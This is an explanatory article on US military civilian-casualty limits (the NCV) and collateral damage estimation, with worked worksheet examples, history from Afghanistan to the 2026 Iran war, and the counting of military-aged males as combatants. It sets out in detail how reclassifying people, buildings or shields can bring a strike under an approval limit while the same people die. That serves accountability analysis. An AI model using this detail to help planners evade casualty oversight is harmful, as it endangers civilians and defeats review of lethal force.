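# Reclassification and civilian-casualty limits in military targeting

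## What civilian-casualty limits are and how they can be met

A civilian-casualty limit is a number of expected civilian deaths or injuries above which a military strike needs approval from a higher authority or may not go ahead. Planners use a procedure called collateral damage estimation to predict how many civilians a strike will kill or injure. They compare this casualty estimate with the limit, then either proceed or send the request up the chain of command. Most public information about such limits concerns the United States, whose armed forces called theirs the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV).

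The estimate counts only some of the people a strike may hurt. A shopkeeper standing beside the target adds one to it, but an enemy fighter in the same spot adds nothing. The total therefore depends on how planners classify people as well as on where the bomb falls. Reclassifying someone can bring a strike under the limit even though the same people die. The change may be correct (the shopkeeper turns out to be a gunman), a mistake, or a deliberate way to avoid the limit, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

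### Who counts as a civilian, and what the law asks

The law of armed conflict divides people into those a party may attack and those it may not. Just Security's *Expert Q&A*, a legal primer on the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, sets out the categories. In a war between states, each side may attack members of the other's armed forces at any time because of their status, even when they are not fighting, unless they have surrendered or are captured or wounded. Lawyers widely accept that the same rule applies to organised armed groups, but disagree on whether it covers every member or only those with a continuous combat role. People outside these categories are civilians.

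Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Operating a weapon, passing on target information and acting as a lookout during an operation all count as direct participation. General work in war production and political or economic support do not. Lawyers dispute when each period of participation starts and ends for someone who takes part repeatedly. So planners who agree on the facts but read the law differently may disagree about whether an armed group's cook, or a lookout who has gone home for the night, is protected.

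Planners also often lack the facts to classify a person, and then they need a default status. Under the US Defense Department's law of war manual, in a passage that Lawfare reproduces, commanders are to presume that a person is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. They judge in good faith how much information is enough.

Nearby civilians do not make a lawful target immune from attack. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack only if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The attacker must weigh these unlike things before the attack, using the information reasonably available. In BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, Geoffrey Corn, a former military lawyer, says that no table in law or doctrine equates a tank with two civilian casualties.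 Attackers must also take feasible precautions, including checking that the target is what they think it is.

A casualty limit is a policy rule added to the requirements of the law. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the instruction that then governed US estimates, officially defines the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV). The rules of engagement, which are the orders that say when, against whom and on whose authority forces may use force, set the NCV. If the estimated civilian casualties exceeded it, the regional command had to forward the target to the defence secretary or the president, unless the rules of engagement delegated the decision. The instruction describes its method as a way to accommodate policy limits that go beyond the law, and it warns against treating the method as evidence of what customary law requires.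 A former senior military lawyer told BuzzFeed News that the NCV was "a way of deciding who can approve the attack", not whether the attack could happen.

A strike can pass either test and fail the other. One that planners expect to kill three civilians falls under a limit of ten, yet it may be unlawful if the target is one unimportant sentry. A strike expected to kill forty exceeds the limit but may still be lawful if the expected military advantage is great enough. In practice, troops can end up checking the number instead of making the legal judgement. BuzzFeed News reported an intelligence source's account of a conversation in a special operations drone unit, where someone asked how the team decided that too many civilians were present. A soldier replied, "As long as it's under 10, we're good to take the shot."

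Under the 2015 instruction's glossary, a person's class determines whether they count toward the casualty estimate. The glossary defines the estimate as the total of civilian and "noncombatant" casualties, where noncombatants are military medics, chaplains, prisoners and the wounded. It classes incidental harm to people who would be lawful targets as "additional damage", which is not included in the total.

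### A dispute about four men

The US limit grew out of an argument over classification, according to Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who gave his account to the trade publication Defense Daily in 2021. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the US war in Afghanistan, he headed the Predator drone operations cell under Lieutenant General Chuck Wald, who commanded the air campaign. A CIA Predator found Mullah Omar, the Taliban leader, walking out of his house in Kandahar towards his car. Wald moved to order a strike. A lawyer at the Florida headquarters of Central Command, which was responsible for the war, objected that the four people standing around Omar were civilians. Gersten said they were bodyguards and that his side had been watching Omar for three days. The answer was, "You can't prove that, major." Omar drove off and the Americans lost him.

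Several months later, Gersten says, Central Command held a conference to set numbers in advance. He says openly that the purpose was to give commanders numbers to cite against "the lawyers and other second guessers". Before armed drones, by his account, the commander or sometimes the pilot judged proportionality. Drone video showed many people the same picture and gave them time to argue about it. With a number already agreed, Wald could have reasoned, "NCV value of 6. There's 4. I'm in."

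That calculation leaves open whether the four men were civilians. Their status makes no difference under a limit of six, because Wald could have fired on his own authority even if all four were civilians. Under a limit of zero, it would have determined whether he needed higher approval, and doubt about even one man would have been enough to require it. A numerical limit thus leaves disputes about classification unresolved but confines them to strikes where the answer would put the estimate over the limit.

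*The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike* (Woods, 2015), which draws on interviews with Wald and his deputy David Deptula, gives a different account from Gersten's. In it, Omar went into another building, and the Predator then fired at a vehicle outside, killing several bodyguards while he escaped. Wald said he first learned of the strike when an unknown voice on his radio cleared the drone to fire. Nobody is sure who gave that order, as The Intercept (2015) also reports. In this account the dispute is over who controlled the drone, and no lawyer is mentioned. A lawyer may have stopped Wald before someone else cleared the shot, but Gersten's recollection that Omar simply drove away is hard to reconcile with a missile strike. Defense Daily's report on the conference quotes only Gersten, a participant recalling events from twenty years earlier. He also thinks commanders, not lawyers,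 should make these decisions.

### From thirty to zero, and out of doctrine

By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the limit was 30. Human Rights Watch reported that Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, had to personally authorise any strike estimated to cause more than 30 civilian casualties. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for that war, puts the limit at 29. A Business Insider article on the Pentagon's threshold quotes him as saying that 29 was "not a problem" but 30 meant going to Rumsfeld or President Bush. The same article cites a book by Andrew Cockburn in which an Air Force general says that commanders made at least 50 requests to risk 30 or more civilian lives and that none were refused.

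Defense Daily reports that the term NCV was in use by 2011. BuzzFeed News gives a later value of 6 for Iraq, and one as low as 1 for Afghanistan during the troop surge. Under President Obama, the value for most targets was zero for long stretches, including much of the air war against ISIS. Defense Daily says that rule was loosened at the end of 2016, which looks too late because Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* appeared in April of that year. Forces News' *US Civilian Casualties* cited anonymous Pentagon officials who said the rules could permit ten civilian casualties in some areas. Values also differed by unit, operation and target, so several of these figures may have applied at the same time.

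Gersten was by then a deputy commander in the campaign against ISIS. He remembers waking General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, to ask for authority to go to 15, and he says Austin told him to use his own judgement "100 times out of 100". If his memory and the Iraq figure are both right, the limit seldom stopped a strike that a commander wanted. But it could delay one, since Gersten adds that a full discussion of a target could take hours. Staff with a fleeting target would therefore have had a reason to stay under the limit even if they expected approval.

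The Pentagon dropped the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV) in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the department had not found such values "either effective or useful" and that their removal was among the lessons in the revised, classified instruction on estimation. Outside specialists disagree about whether the change put civilians at greater risk.

### What applies in 2026

The law on targeting still applies without the NCV. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the 1977 treaty that spells out many of the rules, but Just Security's lawyers hold that its core targeting provisions generally bind all three as customary law. US forces also work under the classified instruction on estimation and under each operation's rules of engagement, which are normally secret, may be stricter than the law and may require higher approval for particular strikes. The 2018 decision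 removed the NCV from the general method, but outsiders cannot tell from that whether the orders for a particular campaign contain a number under another name.

Officials have publicly described the rules for the Iran campaign mostly in general terms. Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026) quotes Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, promising "No stupid rules of engagement" on 2 March. Democracy Now! quoted him as saying that US forces had "maximum authorities granted personally by the president and yours truly". The memo in Breaking Defense's headline came from the admiral who heads Central Command, and his spokesman called it a "general reminder to the force". None of these remarks includes a figure, and Just Security's lawyers write that they cannot speculate about the planning and verification processes in this war. These statements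 don't establish whether a number decides who approves a strike on Iran, or what that number would be.

Meanwhile, fewer staff remain who might catch a wrong estimate. Former personnel told ProPublica that around 90 per cent of the Pentagon's civilian-harm mission was gone, and that Central Command had cut one team from ten people to one before refilling a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reports that the administration has dismissed top military lawyers without cause since January 2025. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, July 2026) reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

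### Three ways to get under a limit

Suppose an enemy commander is sitting in a farmyard with five other people near him. Planners class all five as civilians and expect the bomb they have chosen to hurt every one of them. The local officer may approve strikes expected to hurt up to two civilians, so this strike is over the officer's limit.

Planners can lower the estimate by changing the strike, which is called mitigation. If they choose a smaller warhead or move the aim point to the far side of the yard, the estimate falls from five to two because three people are now out of reach. The 2015 instruction recognises five techniques: using a delayed fuze so that the warhead is buried before it explodes, using a fuze that sets it off in the air, changing the direction of approach, shifting the aim point, and using the shelter that walls or other buildings give. Some of these reduce one danger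 but increase another, as when an air burst spares buildings from blast but throws more fragments at people in the open.

They can instead change a figure that goes into the estimate. For example, they might replace a count of five people from a drone's video with a figure of two from a table of typical population density for a farmyard at that hour. This lowers the estimate to two, although the bomb would still hurt five people. Such revisions often improve the estimate, and people can use bad inputs without bad intent. Garlasco recalls that planners in 2003 used historical census figures for Iraq. In Mosul on 17 March 2017, a US bomb aimed at two snipers set off explosives that ISIS had placed in the building, killing more than 100 civilians. The officer who approved the strike did not know civilians were inside, and the military's investigator concluded that he would have refused had he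 known. An estimate based on what that officer believed about the building could have met a very low limit.

The last way to meet the limit is to reclassify people. The planners keep the same bomb and the same headcount but decide that three of the five people are the commander's guards. The estimate is again two, and the bomb again hurts five people. Two is the right count if the three are fighters, but if they are farmhands, the true civilian count is five, while the recorded count, which depends on the planners' labels, is two.

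| What the planners change | People the bomb would hurt | Casualty estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| The strike: smaller warhead or new aim point | 2 | 2 |
| An input: density table in place of the video count | 5 | 2 |
| The categories: three of the five become guards | 5 | 2 |

An officer who sees only the last column cannot tell the three altered plans apart. Reclassification can apply to targets, strikes and buildings as well as to people. A target may move into a class with a higher limit, and a strike may get a label, such as self-defence, that takes it outside the limit. Under the 2015 instruction, a command could gain the option of striking a protected site by giving it a second database entry with a "hostile" code and taking it off the no-strike list.

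### What a source can prove about a reclassification

Accusations that an army relabels people to satisfy a limit tend to mix three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that a category lowered the count, which can be proved by a written definition or a record that shows the same people under two labels. A stronger claim is that those who used the category knew it lowered the count. Proving this requires something like a warning they received or a message in which they discuss the effect. The strongest claim is that they used the category because it lowered the count. This calls for a statement of purpose, or at least a pattern, such as labels that change only when the estimate exceeds the limit.

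Whether a planner misclassifies civilians by mistake or knowingly matters in law as well as in assigning blame. Proportionality requires a good-faith judgement based on the information reasonably available. A planner who mistakes three farmhands for guards after a proper check may therefore have acted lawfully, but one who records them as guards while knowing they are farmhands has not judged in good faith.

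Gersten's account supports none of the three claims. The disputed classification in his story raised the civilian count, because the lawyer treated unidentified men as civilians. Gersten does describe a motive, but it concerns the limit itself, which Central Command wanted set high enough to end such arguments.

According to Just Security, a Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. The site had been a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard many years before, but Just Security describes it as "undeniably civilian" by the time of the strike. Washington Examiner's *'No stupid rules of engagement' for US when it comes to war in Iran* cites local media reports that more than 150 people died, many of them young girls. The building's history makes it possible that an old military label survived in a database and that the children were therefore left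 out of the casualty estimate. Proving that the label lowered the count would require the database entry that the planners used.

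## How expected civilian casualties are calculated

The December 2015 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, CJCSI 3160.01B, is the fullest public account of the US method. Later versions have replaced it, so current practice may differ. The calculation can be done by hand, and its steps show where a decision about what a building is for, or why a person is standing beside a target, changes the casualty estimate that a commander compares with the limit.

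### Five levels, and a number only at the last

Analysts work through up to five levels, and at each one they draw a hazard area around the target and look for civilian buildings, gathering places or people inside it. If they find none, the result is "low" and they can stop. If they find any, the result is "high" and they move to the next level, where they use more exact information about the weapon and accept more restrictions on its use. The hazard area usually shrinks with each level, because a radius that has to cover every bomb in the inventory is larger than the radius for one bomb with a particular fuze.

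Most decisions about categories come at level 1. The analyst confirms that someone has identified the target, outlines it, checks that the rules of engagement allow an attack on it and decides whether it also serves civilians. The analyst then draws the hazard area, using a single radius for nearly all conventional US weapons, and searches it for protected sites and human shields. Finally, the analyst checks for anything that could release toxic material, cause a flood or otherwise endanger health over a wide area. If the analyst finds no problems, commanders may use almost any conventional weapon.

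At level 2 the analyst assumes a precision-guided weapon without choosing a particular one, and at level 3 the analyst chooses the warhead and fuze. Through level 3, the radius is the distance beyond which a person standing in the open in a summer uniform has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. Level 4 instead assumes that civilians are indoors and that the main danger to them is a collapsing building. The analyst looks up how far away a building of a given construction must be to suffer less than 1 per cent structural damage from the blast. Level 4 also generally requires bombs to explode underground or inside the target building, where earth or walls catch the fragments.

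None of these steps produces a casualty estimate. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing on an earlier edition of the method, has a table that lists casualties as "NO" for levels 1 to 4 and "YES" only for level 5. A strike rated low at level 3 thus counts as one that will hurt no civilians, although someone at the edge of the hazard area could face nearly a one-in-ten chance of a serious wound. The strike has no casualty estimate, so nobody compares it with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV).

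Categories therefore affect the limit before anyone estimates casualties, because they determine which strikes reach level 5. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, a target that also serves civilians always goes to level 5. So does a target with human shields whom the weapon could hurt, unless they are there by choice, and a target near an outdoor gathering place that is inside the level 3 hazard area. A wholly military target with nothing civilian within the weapon's reach does not. Analysts may not leave out a building because it is small, but they may leave out one that is clearly uninhabitable, such as an animal pen, a dilapidated shack or a roofless building. They could therefore miss a family sheltering in a bombed-out house.

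### The formula and a worked example

At level 5 the analyst fills in one line of a worksheet for each civilian building or outdoor place that the weapon can affect:

Casualty estimate = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

The affected area is a building's length times its width times its number of floors, times the fraction of the building inside the hazard area. Analysts estimate that fraction by eye, in steps of 5 per cent. Population density is the number of people per 1,000 square feet, with separate figures for day, night and special events such as a religious holiday. The casualty factor is the share of those people likely to become casualties, and is either 1.0 or 0.25. It is 1.0 for people outdoors. For people in a building near the target, it is 1.0 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the weapon's radius, and 0.25 if the building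 lies only in the outer half.

The analyst adds up the lines, any human shields who count, and any casualties that specialists predict from toxic releases or floods, then rounds the total up to a whole number. If the total is at or below the NCV, the target is "5 low". If it is above, the target is "5 high" and goes up for approval.

In this example, a 4,000-square-foot building stands near a target. Half of it is inside the hazard area, and the NCV is 3. The densities are invented because the table in the released instruction lists building types but the figures are blank. Regional commands are responsible for their own areas' figures, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces the tables for them.

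| How the analyst enters the building | Affected square feet | People per 1,000 square feet | Casualty factor | Estimate | Result with an NCV of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, partly in the inner half of the radius | 2,000 | 6 | 1.0 | 12 | High |
| Housing, reached only by the outer half | 2,000 | 6 | 0.25 | 3 | Low |
| Warehouse, partly in the inner half | 2,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | Low |

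Planners can lower the estimate from 12 to 3 by moving the aim point away from the building. (The affected fraction would probably fall as well, which the example ignores.) They can lower it from 12 to 1 by changing only the entry for what the building is used for, with the same bomb and the same aim point. If the building really is a warehouse, 1 is the better estimate and 12 was a mistake. But if displaced families have moved into the warehouse at the density of ordinary housing, the strike should still hurt about 12 people, although the worksheet gives 1.

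Rounding matters most near the limit. With a density of 6.5 in the middle row, the result is 3.25, which rounds up to 4 and requires higher approval. If the NCV is zero, any fraction of a person rounds up to one and exceeds it. Classifying the building as a warehouse then doesn't help, because even one worker per ten thousand square feet puts the estimate over the limit. The strike is within the limit only if the building is removed from the worksheet or its density is reduced to zero.

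The Joint Chiefs of Staff base the density table on standard maximum densities, so on an ordinary day a building should usually hold fewer people than the table predicts. Some corrections that lower an estimate will therefore make it more accurate. The Joint Chiefs also insist that nobody present a level 5 estimate as a precise "casualty count", because there is no exact way to predict how many civilians are in a place. A commander with an NCV of 3 must nevertheless treat an estimate of 4 differently from an estimate of 3.

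### Which inputs are physical and which are categories

Some inputs to the estimate, such as the length of a building or the weight of a warhead, are measurements that two analysts can check and agree on. Others depend on a decision about what a thing is or why a person is there. The table sorts the main inputs.

| Input | Kind | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead, fuze and aim point | Physical | Set the hazard area and help determine the casualty factor |
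| Floor area | Physical | More affected floor means more people |
| Strength of a nearby building | Physical, but entered as a type | A stronger type gives a smaller hazard area |
| Function of a building | Category | Determines the population density |
| Dual-use or wholly military target | Category | Counts the people inside or leaves them out |
| No-strike status | Category | Keeps a site protected until military use ends the protection |
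| Voluntary or involuntary human shield | Category | Leaves the person out or adds one to the total |

The density table has rows for building types such as slums, village houses, schools, hospitals, restaurants, warehouses and stadiums, but none for a building of unknown function. Analysts who cannot tell how strongly a building is built may enter "unknown" at level 4 and use an average value, but at level 5 they have to choose a function. The edition that the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in February 2009 listed buildings of unknown function as protected objects, but the 2015 lists do not include them. Analysts in 2015 still had to include any habitable building, so the change may have made little difference to whether they counted one of unknown function, but it left them without a stated default for what the building was.

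Under the instruction, if intelligence or a commander on the ground has a better figure for the number of people in a particular place, the analyst should use it instead of the figure from the density table. The better figure stays valid only while the surveillance continues. In the earlier farmyard example, planners did the opposite and replaced a count from live video with a lower figure from a density table.

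When buildings near a target differ in construction, the analyst may work from the weakest one or assess each separately. The Joint Chiefs of Staff explain that assuming weaker construction could produce a higher casualty estimate, and that assuming stronger construction might produce a lower one. This is good evidence for two earlier claims, that a category can lower the count and that the people who wrote the method knew it. It is not evidence that any analyst picked the stronger type to lower the estimate. Analysts must apply their approach consistently and record their assumptions in the target's electronic folder, so a later reviewer with access could look for a pattern of such choices.

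### Dual-use and wholly military buildings

A dual-use facility is a military target that also serves civilians, such as a telephone exchange that carries both army and household calls. Commanders use current intelligence to decide whether a site is dual-use. This classification has a larger effect than any other on the worksheet.

Suppose the 4,000-square-foot building is now the target, again with half of it inside the hazard area and six people per 1,000 square feet. If the building is dual-use, the analyst counts everyone in the affected half as a civilian casualty unless intelligence is more specific. The casualty factor is always 1.0, so the estimate is 12. Burying the bomb does not reduce the estimate, because analysts must assume that the building gives its occupants no shelter from fragments and use the larger radius for an unburied weapon. If the commander decides instead that the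 building serves only the army, the analyst leaves it off the worksheet and it adds nothing to the estimate. With no civilian object or other hazard in reach, the strike does not reach level 5. The law still requires the commander to weigh any civilians expected inside, but the procedure no longer produces a number for them.

The boundary between military and dual-use sites can be unclear, as with an arms factory that has a civilian workforce. In one passage, the Joint Chiefs of Staff exclude from the dual-use class any site that exclusively supports military operations. But in the questions that analysts answer at level 1, a facility is dual-use if it provides both civilian and military goods or services, or if it is "manned or operated by civilians". The factory is wholly military under the first passage, so its workers are not counted, but dual-use under the second, so all of them are.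 A planner could defend either reading from the text, and the two readings give very different casualty totals for the same workers.

In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff required analysts to count civilians "working" inside a dual-use target. By 2015 the rule covered all civilians present, including visitors and residents. But the 2015 edition also introduced a calculation for large dual-use sites that counts only the part of the site within the weapon's radius. This could considerably lower the estimate for a sprawling power station, often correctly, because a bomb at one end may not reach the other.

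### How a protected site loses its status

Schools, hospitals, mosques, homes and many utilities start out as no-strike entities, meaning sites that forces may not attack and must consider when they strike something nearby. A site can lose this status if the enemy uses it for military purposes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a school where fighters store weapons. If the school has stopped teaching, it may become a wholly military target. If children still attend, it is dual-use, and the people inside still count toward the civilian casualty estimate.

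That distinction was less clear in the earlier edition. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that a protected building was not dual-use if enemy fighters occupied it for military purposes and the enemy had received notice. By 2015 the building also had to have stopped serving a legitimate civilian purpose, which protects pupils in a school with a weapons store. However, the general condition about notice was gone, and the 2015 text mentions a warning only in a footnote about hospitals.

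Normally only the regional commander or a designated representative can change a site's status on the no-strike list, and the command must record the time and the reason. Those records could help anyone investigating why a category changed. A reason accompanied by new intelligence would suggest an honest correction, while several changes made just after estimates had exceeded the limit would be more suspicious. The target list does not have to be updated first when troops are taking fire from the site, or when intelligence confirms military use and the need to strike is urgent, although planners also have the least time in those cases to check who is inside.

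A site's recorded status can become outdated when its use changes from civilian to military or back. If a former civilian site shows no sign of returning to its old function after 12 months, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend that staff work to delete its protected entry and keep the military one. Analysts are supposed to review the site afterwards. Imagery for an estimate should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if the commander grants a waiver because nothing seems to have changed. A school can reopen or an office can fill with displaced people much faster than that.

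For the Norwegian Refugee Council, which helps displaced people, McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026) reviewed conflicts in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Gaza, Iran, Lebanon, Sudan and Ukraine in *Speed, Scale and Disregard*. They conclude that some parties to these conflicts are "overly broad in characterising civilian objects as military objectives". One reason they give is the idea that a force may attack what the enemy fights with and also whatever sustains the enemy's war effort.

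The US Joint Staff briefing describes a lawful military objective as something that contributes to the enemy's "warfighting/war sustaining effort", and the 2015 US definition of a protected site uses similar language. The more broadly "war sustaining" is interpreted, the more power plants, fuel depots and factories qualify as military objectives. Most of these would still be dual-use, so the people inside them would count toward the casualty estimate. People elsewhere who depend on them would be harder to count. McAvoy and colleagues describe how a power failure stops water treatment, health care and refrigeration. The American worksheet has a place for people hurt by toxic releases or floods, but none for patients who die because a strike cuts power to a hospital miles away.

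The council's finding concerns which objects armed forces attack. On its own, it does not show that a broad category lowered a casualty estimate in any of the six conflicts, or that anyone adopted one to satisfy a limit. McAvoy and colleagues also report that in many cases the attacker targets the civilian population itself, and a party trying to hit civilians does not need a broad category to do so.

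### Human shields

Human shields are the only group that analysts count person by person, without applying a density or casualty factor. The Joint Chiefs of Staff classify them by how they came to be there. Civilians who deliberately put themselves in the line of fire to stop an attack count as direct participants in hostilities, so analysts leave them out of the estimate. Civilians whom the enemy forced or tricked into being there keep their protection, and each adds one to the estimate. If nobody knows why they are there, analysts must count them as protected.

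In the middle row of the worked example, the estimate is exactly 3 and the NCV is also 3. Surveillance then shows two people on the roof of the target. If they are there against their will, or their reasons are unknown, the total is 5 and the strike needs higher approval. If the analyst records the same two people as volunteers, the total stays at 3 and the local commander can approve the strike.

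The default status helps here because doubt about whether the two people chose to be shields raises the count of expected civilian casualties. To lower it, someone has to conclude that they did choose. The Joint Chiefs suggest studying their "pattern of life", which means watching how they come and go over time. That could reveal a guard at the gate who stops anyone leaving, but it is much weaker evidence of free choice, since a person whose family is under threat may walk to the roof alone every morning.

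The 2015 edition also limits the count to "unmitigated" shields, those the weapon could still hurt after planners have adjusted it. This lowers the total because fewer people are in physical danger. If a smaller warhead destroys the basement and spares the roof, it is right to leave out the two people on the roof, regardless of why they are there.

### Telling mitigation from relabelling

Mitigation is normally recorded in the instructions for the strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require restrictions, such as the type of warhead and a delayed fuze, to be listed with the result. A pilot who uses a different fuze is no longer carrying out the strike that the analyst assessed. Reclassification adds no restriction. If an estimate falls from 12 to 1 while the weapon, fuze, aim point and timing stay the same, the difference must come from the information or the categories. A reviewer can check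 for this without knowing the planner's motives.

The Joint Chiefs describe how each level of mitigation adds restrictions that increase the risk to the mission and to friendly forces. A bomb set to explode underground may fail to destroy the target, and waiting until dark may let the target escape. Changing a building's category from "housing" to "warehouse" adds no such risk for the attacker. Staff under pressure therefore have a reason to look at the categories first, although the instruction does not show how often they do.

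Timing a strike carefully can reduce civilian casualties. Analysts calculate separate estimates for day, night and special events, and a strike is "low" if any one of them is at or below the NCV. The approval then restricts when the strike can take place. Suppose the 4,000-square-foot building is an office with six people per 1,000 square feet by day and 0.5 at night, again with a casualty factor of 1.0. The daytime estimate is 12 and the night estimate is 1, so with an NCV of 3 the result is "Night attack only". If the staff do go home at night, the restriction spares about eleven people.

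This depends on planners having identified the building's function correctly. If displaced families sleep in the office, the estimate of how many people are there at night is wrong, and restricting the strike to night moves it to the hour when most people are inside. The restriction would then increase the harm, even though planners had made a physical change to the strike and recorded it properly. A restriction in the strike order therefore proves that something changed, but no one can establish that the change helped without knowing who uses the building.

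Shielding by walls, trees or other buildings raises a similar problem. It is a physical effect that analysts may assess with approved software or by hand, but anything they judge to be shielded comes off the worksheet. A single yes-or-no decision can therefore reduce the count from 12 people to zero, which makes it more like assigning a category than taking a measurement. The rules are stricter for changes outside the approved list of techniques. Planners may not present these changes as the whole estimate, and they must tell the commander about the assumptions and uncertainties behind any mitigation.

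### What the method leaves out

An analyst who gets every category right will still miss some people. The Joint Chiefs of Staff exclude unknown passers-by, such as people walking down the street and cars on a road, because nobody can reliably predict where they will be. They do count crowds that intelligence can predict, such as those in rush-hour traffic or at a football match or parade. The method also assumes that the weapon works as designed and lands where it should.

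Analysts do not have to produce this kind of estimate for attacks with tank guns, heavy machine guns or aircraft guns and rockets of up to 105 millimetres, although the legal rules still apply. The method also does not restrict self-defence. When time is short, an air controller or aircrew may make a quick verbal estimate in the field, which the Joint Chiefs call a "degraded mode" with more risk.

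The estimate also excludes secondary explosions. If a bomb sets off stored ammunition or fuel, the blast may reach far beyond the hazard area, and planners cannot consistently predict by how much. Commanders are only supposed to keep the extra risk in mind. The March 2017 strike in Mosul's al-Jadidah district, described earlier, involved both hidden explosives and civilians the approving officer did not know about.

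The invented building shows how two such errors multiply. Its estimate was 12, from half the floor area and a density of six people per 1,000 square feet. If hidden explosives bring down the whole building, the affected area doubles and the formula gives 24. If 100 people have also crowded inside for shelter, the density rises to 25 and the formula gives 100. An analyst could therefore follow every step, report 12 and be wrong by a factor of about eight, although these figures are not measurements of the house in Mosul. If planners believe that a house contains only snipers and class it as wholly military, the worksheet has no line for it, so even the 12 is not counted.

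The military's account of al-Jadidah supports none of the three claims about reclassification, because it does not establish how planners categorized the house or whether that category lowered a casualty estimate.

The largest source of error may be misidentifying the target, which happens before any of this arithmetic. In a footnote, the Joint Chiefs of Staff report that, according to feedback from operations, "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification". The analyst who estimates casualties is not mainly responsible for identifying the target, but confirms that someone has identified it and then counts the civilians around it. If a wedding party has been mistaken for a group of fighters, even a careful estimate will leave out the guests, because they are treated as the target.

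People stop counting as civilians once they are positively identified as fighters, and the standard for that identification also became less explicit. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that the object of attack was a legitimate military target. The 2015 definition lists ways of identifying a target, including visual recognition, electronic systems and biometric data, but doesn't specify how certain the identification must be. Regional commands set their own requirements, so the standard in a particular campaign may have been just as strict.

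## Counting military-aged males as combatants

A drone's camera can often show that someone near a target is a man of roughly fighting age without showing what he does. Whether he is included in the civilian count then depends on his default status. In 2012, US officials told reporters that the government counted such men as combatants by default after a drone strike killed them. The military calls them military-aged males (MAMs), a term with no fixed legal meaning.

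### What the New York Times reported in May 2012

Becker and Shane (2012) interviewed three dozen of President Obama's current and former advisers for the New York Times article *Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will*. Citing "several administration officials", whom they did not name, they wrote that the CIA's counting method "in effect" treated every male of military age in a strike zone as a combatant, unless "explicit intelligence" cleared him after his death.

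The reporters used the words "in effect" to describe how the method worked in practice, and they quoted no written rule. The method was for counting the dead, and it counted a man as a civilian only if intelligence proved his innocence after he died. Someone therefore had to look for that evidence after the strike, often in a place where the United States had few people on the ground.

Soon after taking office, Obama set a civilian-casualty limit of zero by telling the CIA that he would personally decide on any strike for which it lacked "near certainty" of no civilian deaths. Becker and Shane write that his order did not significantly change the drone programme, partly because the method of counting military-aged males as combatants "did little to box him in".

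Suppose the CIA is watching a house that holds only seven unidentified men. If the men count as civilians, the strike is over the limit and goes to the president, but if they count as combatants, the expected number of civilian deaths is zero and the CIA can go ahead. However, the officials described a count that the CIA made after strikes, so the effect on approvals is the reporters' inference. The inference is plausible, because if the CIA recorded no civilian deaths from last year's strikes on such houses, it has grounds for predicting none from the next.

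At least one case went to Obama because of the limit. In August 2009 the CIA found Baitullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, at his in-laws' home with his wife. The agency's director warned that a strike would certainly kill innocent people. Obama approved the strike, which killed both Mehsud and his wife. Under the counting method the article describes, the director might not have raised the same objection about a male relative of fighting age.

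Officials defended the method as simple logic. They said that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a senior al-Qaeda member, were "probably up to no good", and that al-Qaeda was too paranoid to let strangers ride along with its weapons. A week later an anonymous official gave ProPublica a narrower version. If the government knew that people in a home were building bombs or planning an attack, it assumed that every fighting-age male there was taking part. This version requires evidence about the house, whereas the Times version requires only that the man died in a strike zone. The White House declined to comment on the record, and it remained unclear whether the method covered all covert strikes or only the CIA's.

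According to the same Times article, some officials outside the CIA had complained to the White House about the method. One called it "guilt by association" that produced "deceptive" estimates, and said, "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are." Three former senior intelligence officials did not believe another official's claim that the number of civilians killed by strikes in Pakistan under Obama was in the "single digits."

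The defence also overlooks that people can be near a fighter for reasons other than belonging to his group. Serle (2016) describes one such case for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom that kept its own tally of drone strikes. Salem bin Ali Jaber was a Yemeni cleric who had preached against al-Qaeda. In August 2012, three fighters came to his village at night and called for him. He brought a cousin, a policeman, for protection, and missiles struck the five men as they argued. Unnamed Yemeni officials said all the dead were al-Qaeda fighters.

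Becker and Shane's sources support the claim that the category lowered the civilian count. Complaints to the White House show that people there had at least heard this claim. The article offers no comparable evidence that anyone adopted the method to lower the count, and the officials who defended it gave a different reason. The timing also counts against the idea that someone invented it to get around Obama's limit. Woods (2012) first attributed the redefinition to the Obama administration, then corrected this to say the policy dated from the Bush years. Obama's officials may have kept it because it made the limit easier to meet, but that would need separate evidence.

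### Brennan's claim of no collateral deaths

On 29 June 2011 John Brennan, then Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said that "there hasn't been a single collateral death" from US counterterrorism operations for nearly a year. Woods (2013) compares this with what officials had been told. When an ABC News interviewer challenged Brennan in 2012, he replied that the government had "no information" about a single civilian death in the period. This claim is weaker, and presuming that unidentified military-aged men are combatants makes it easier to defend, because their deaths then don't count as information about civilian deaths.

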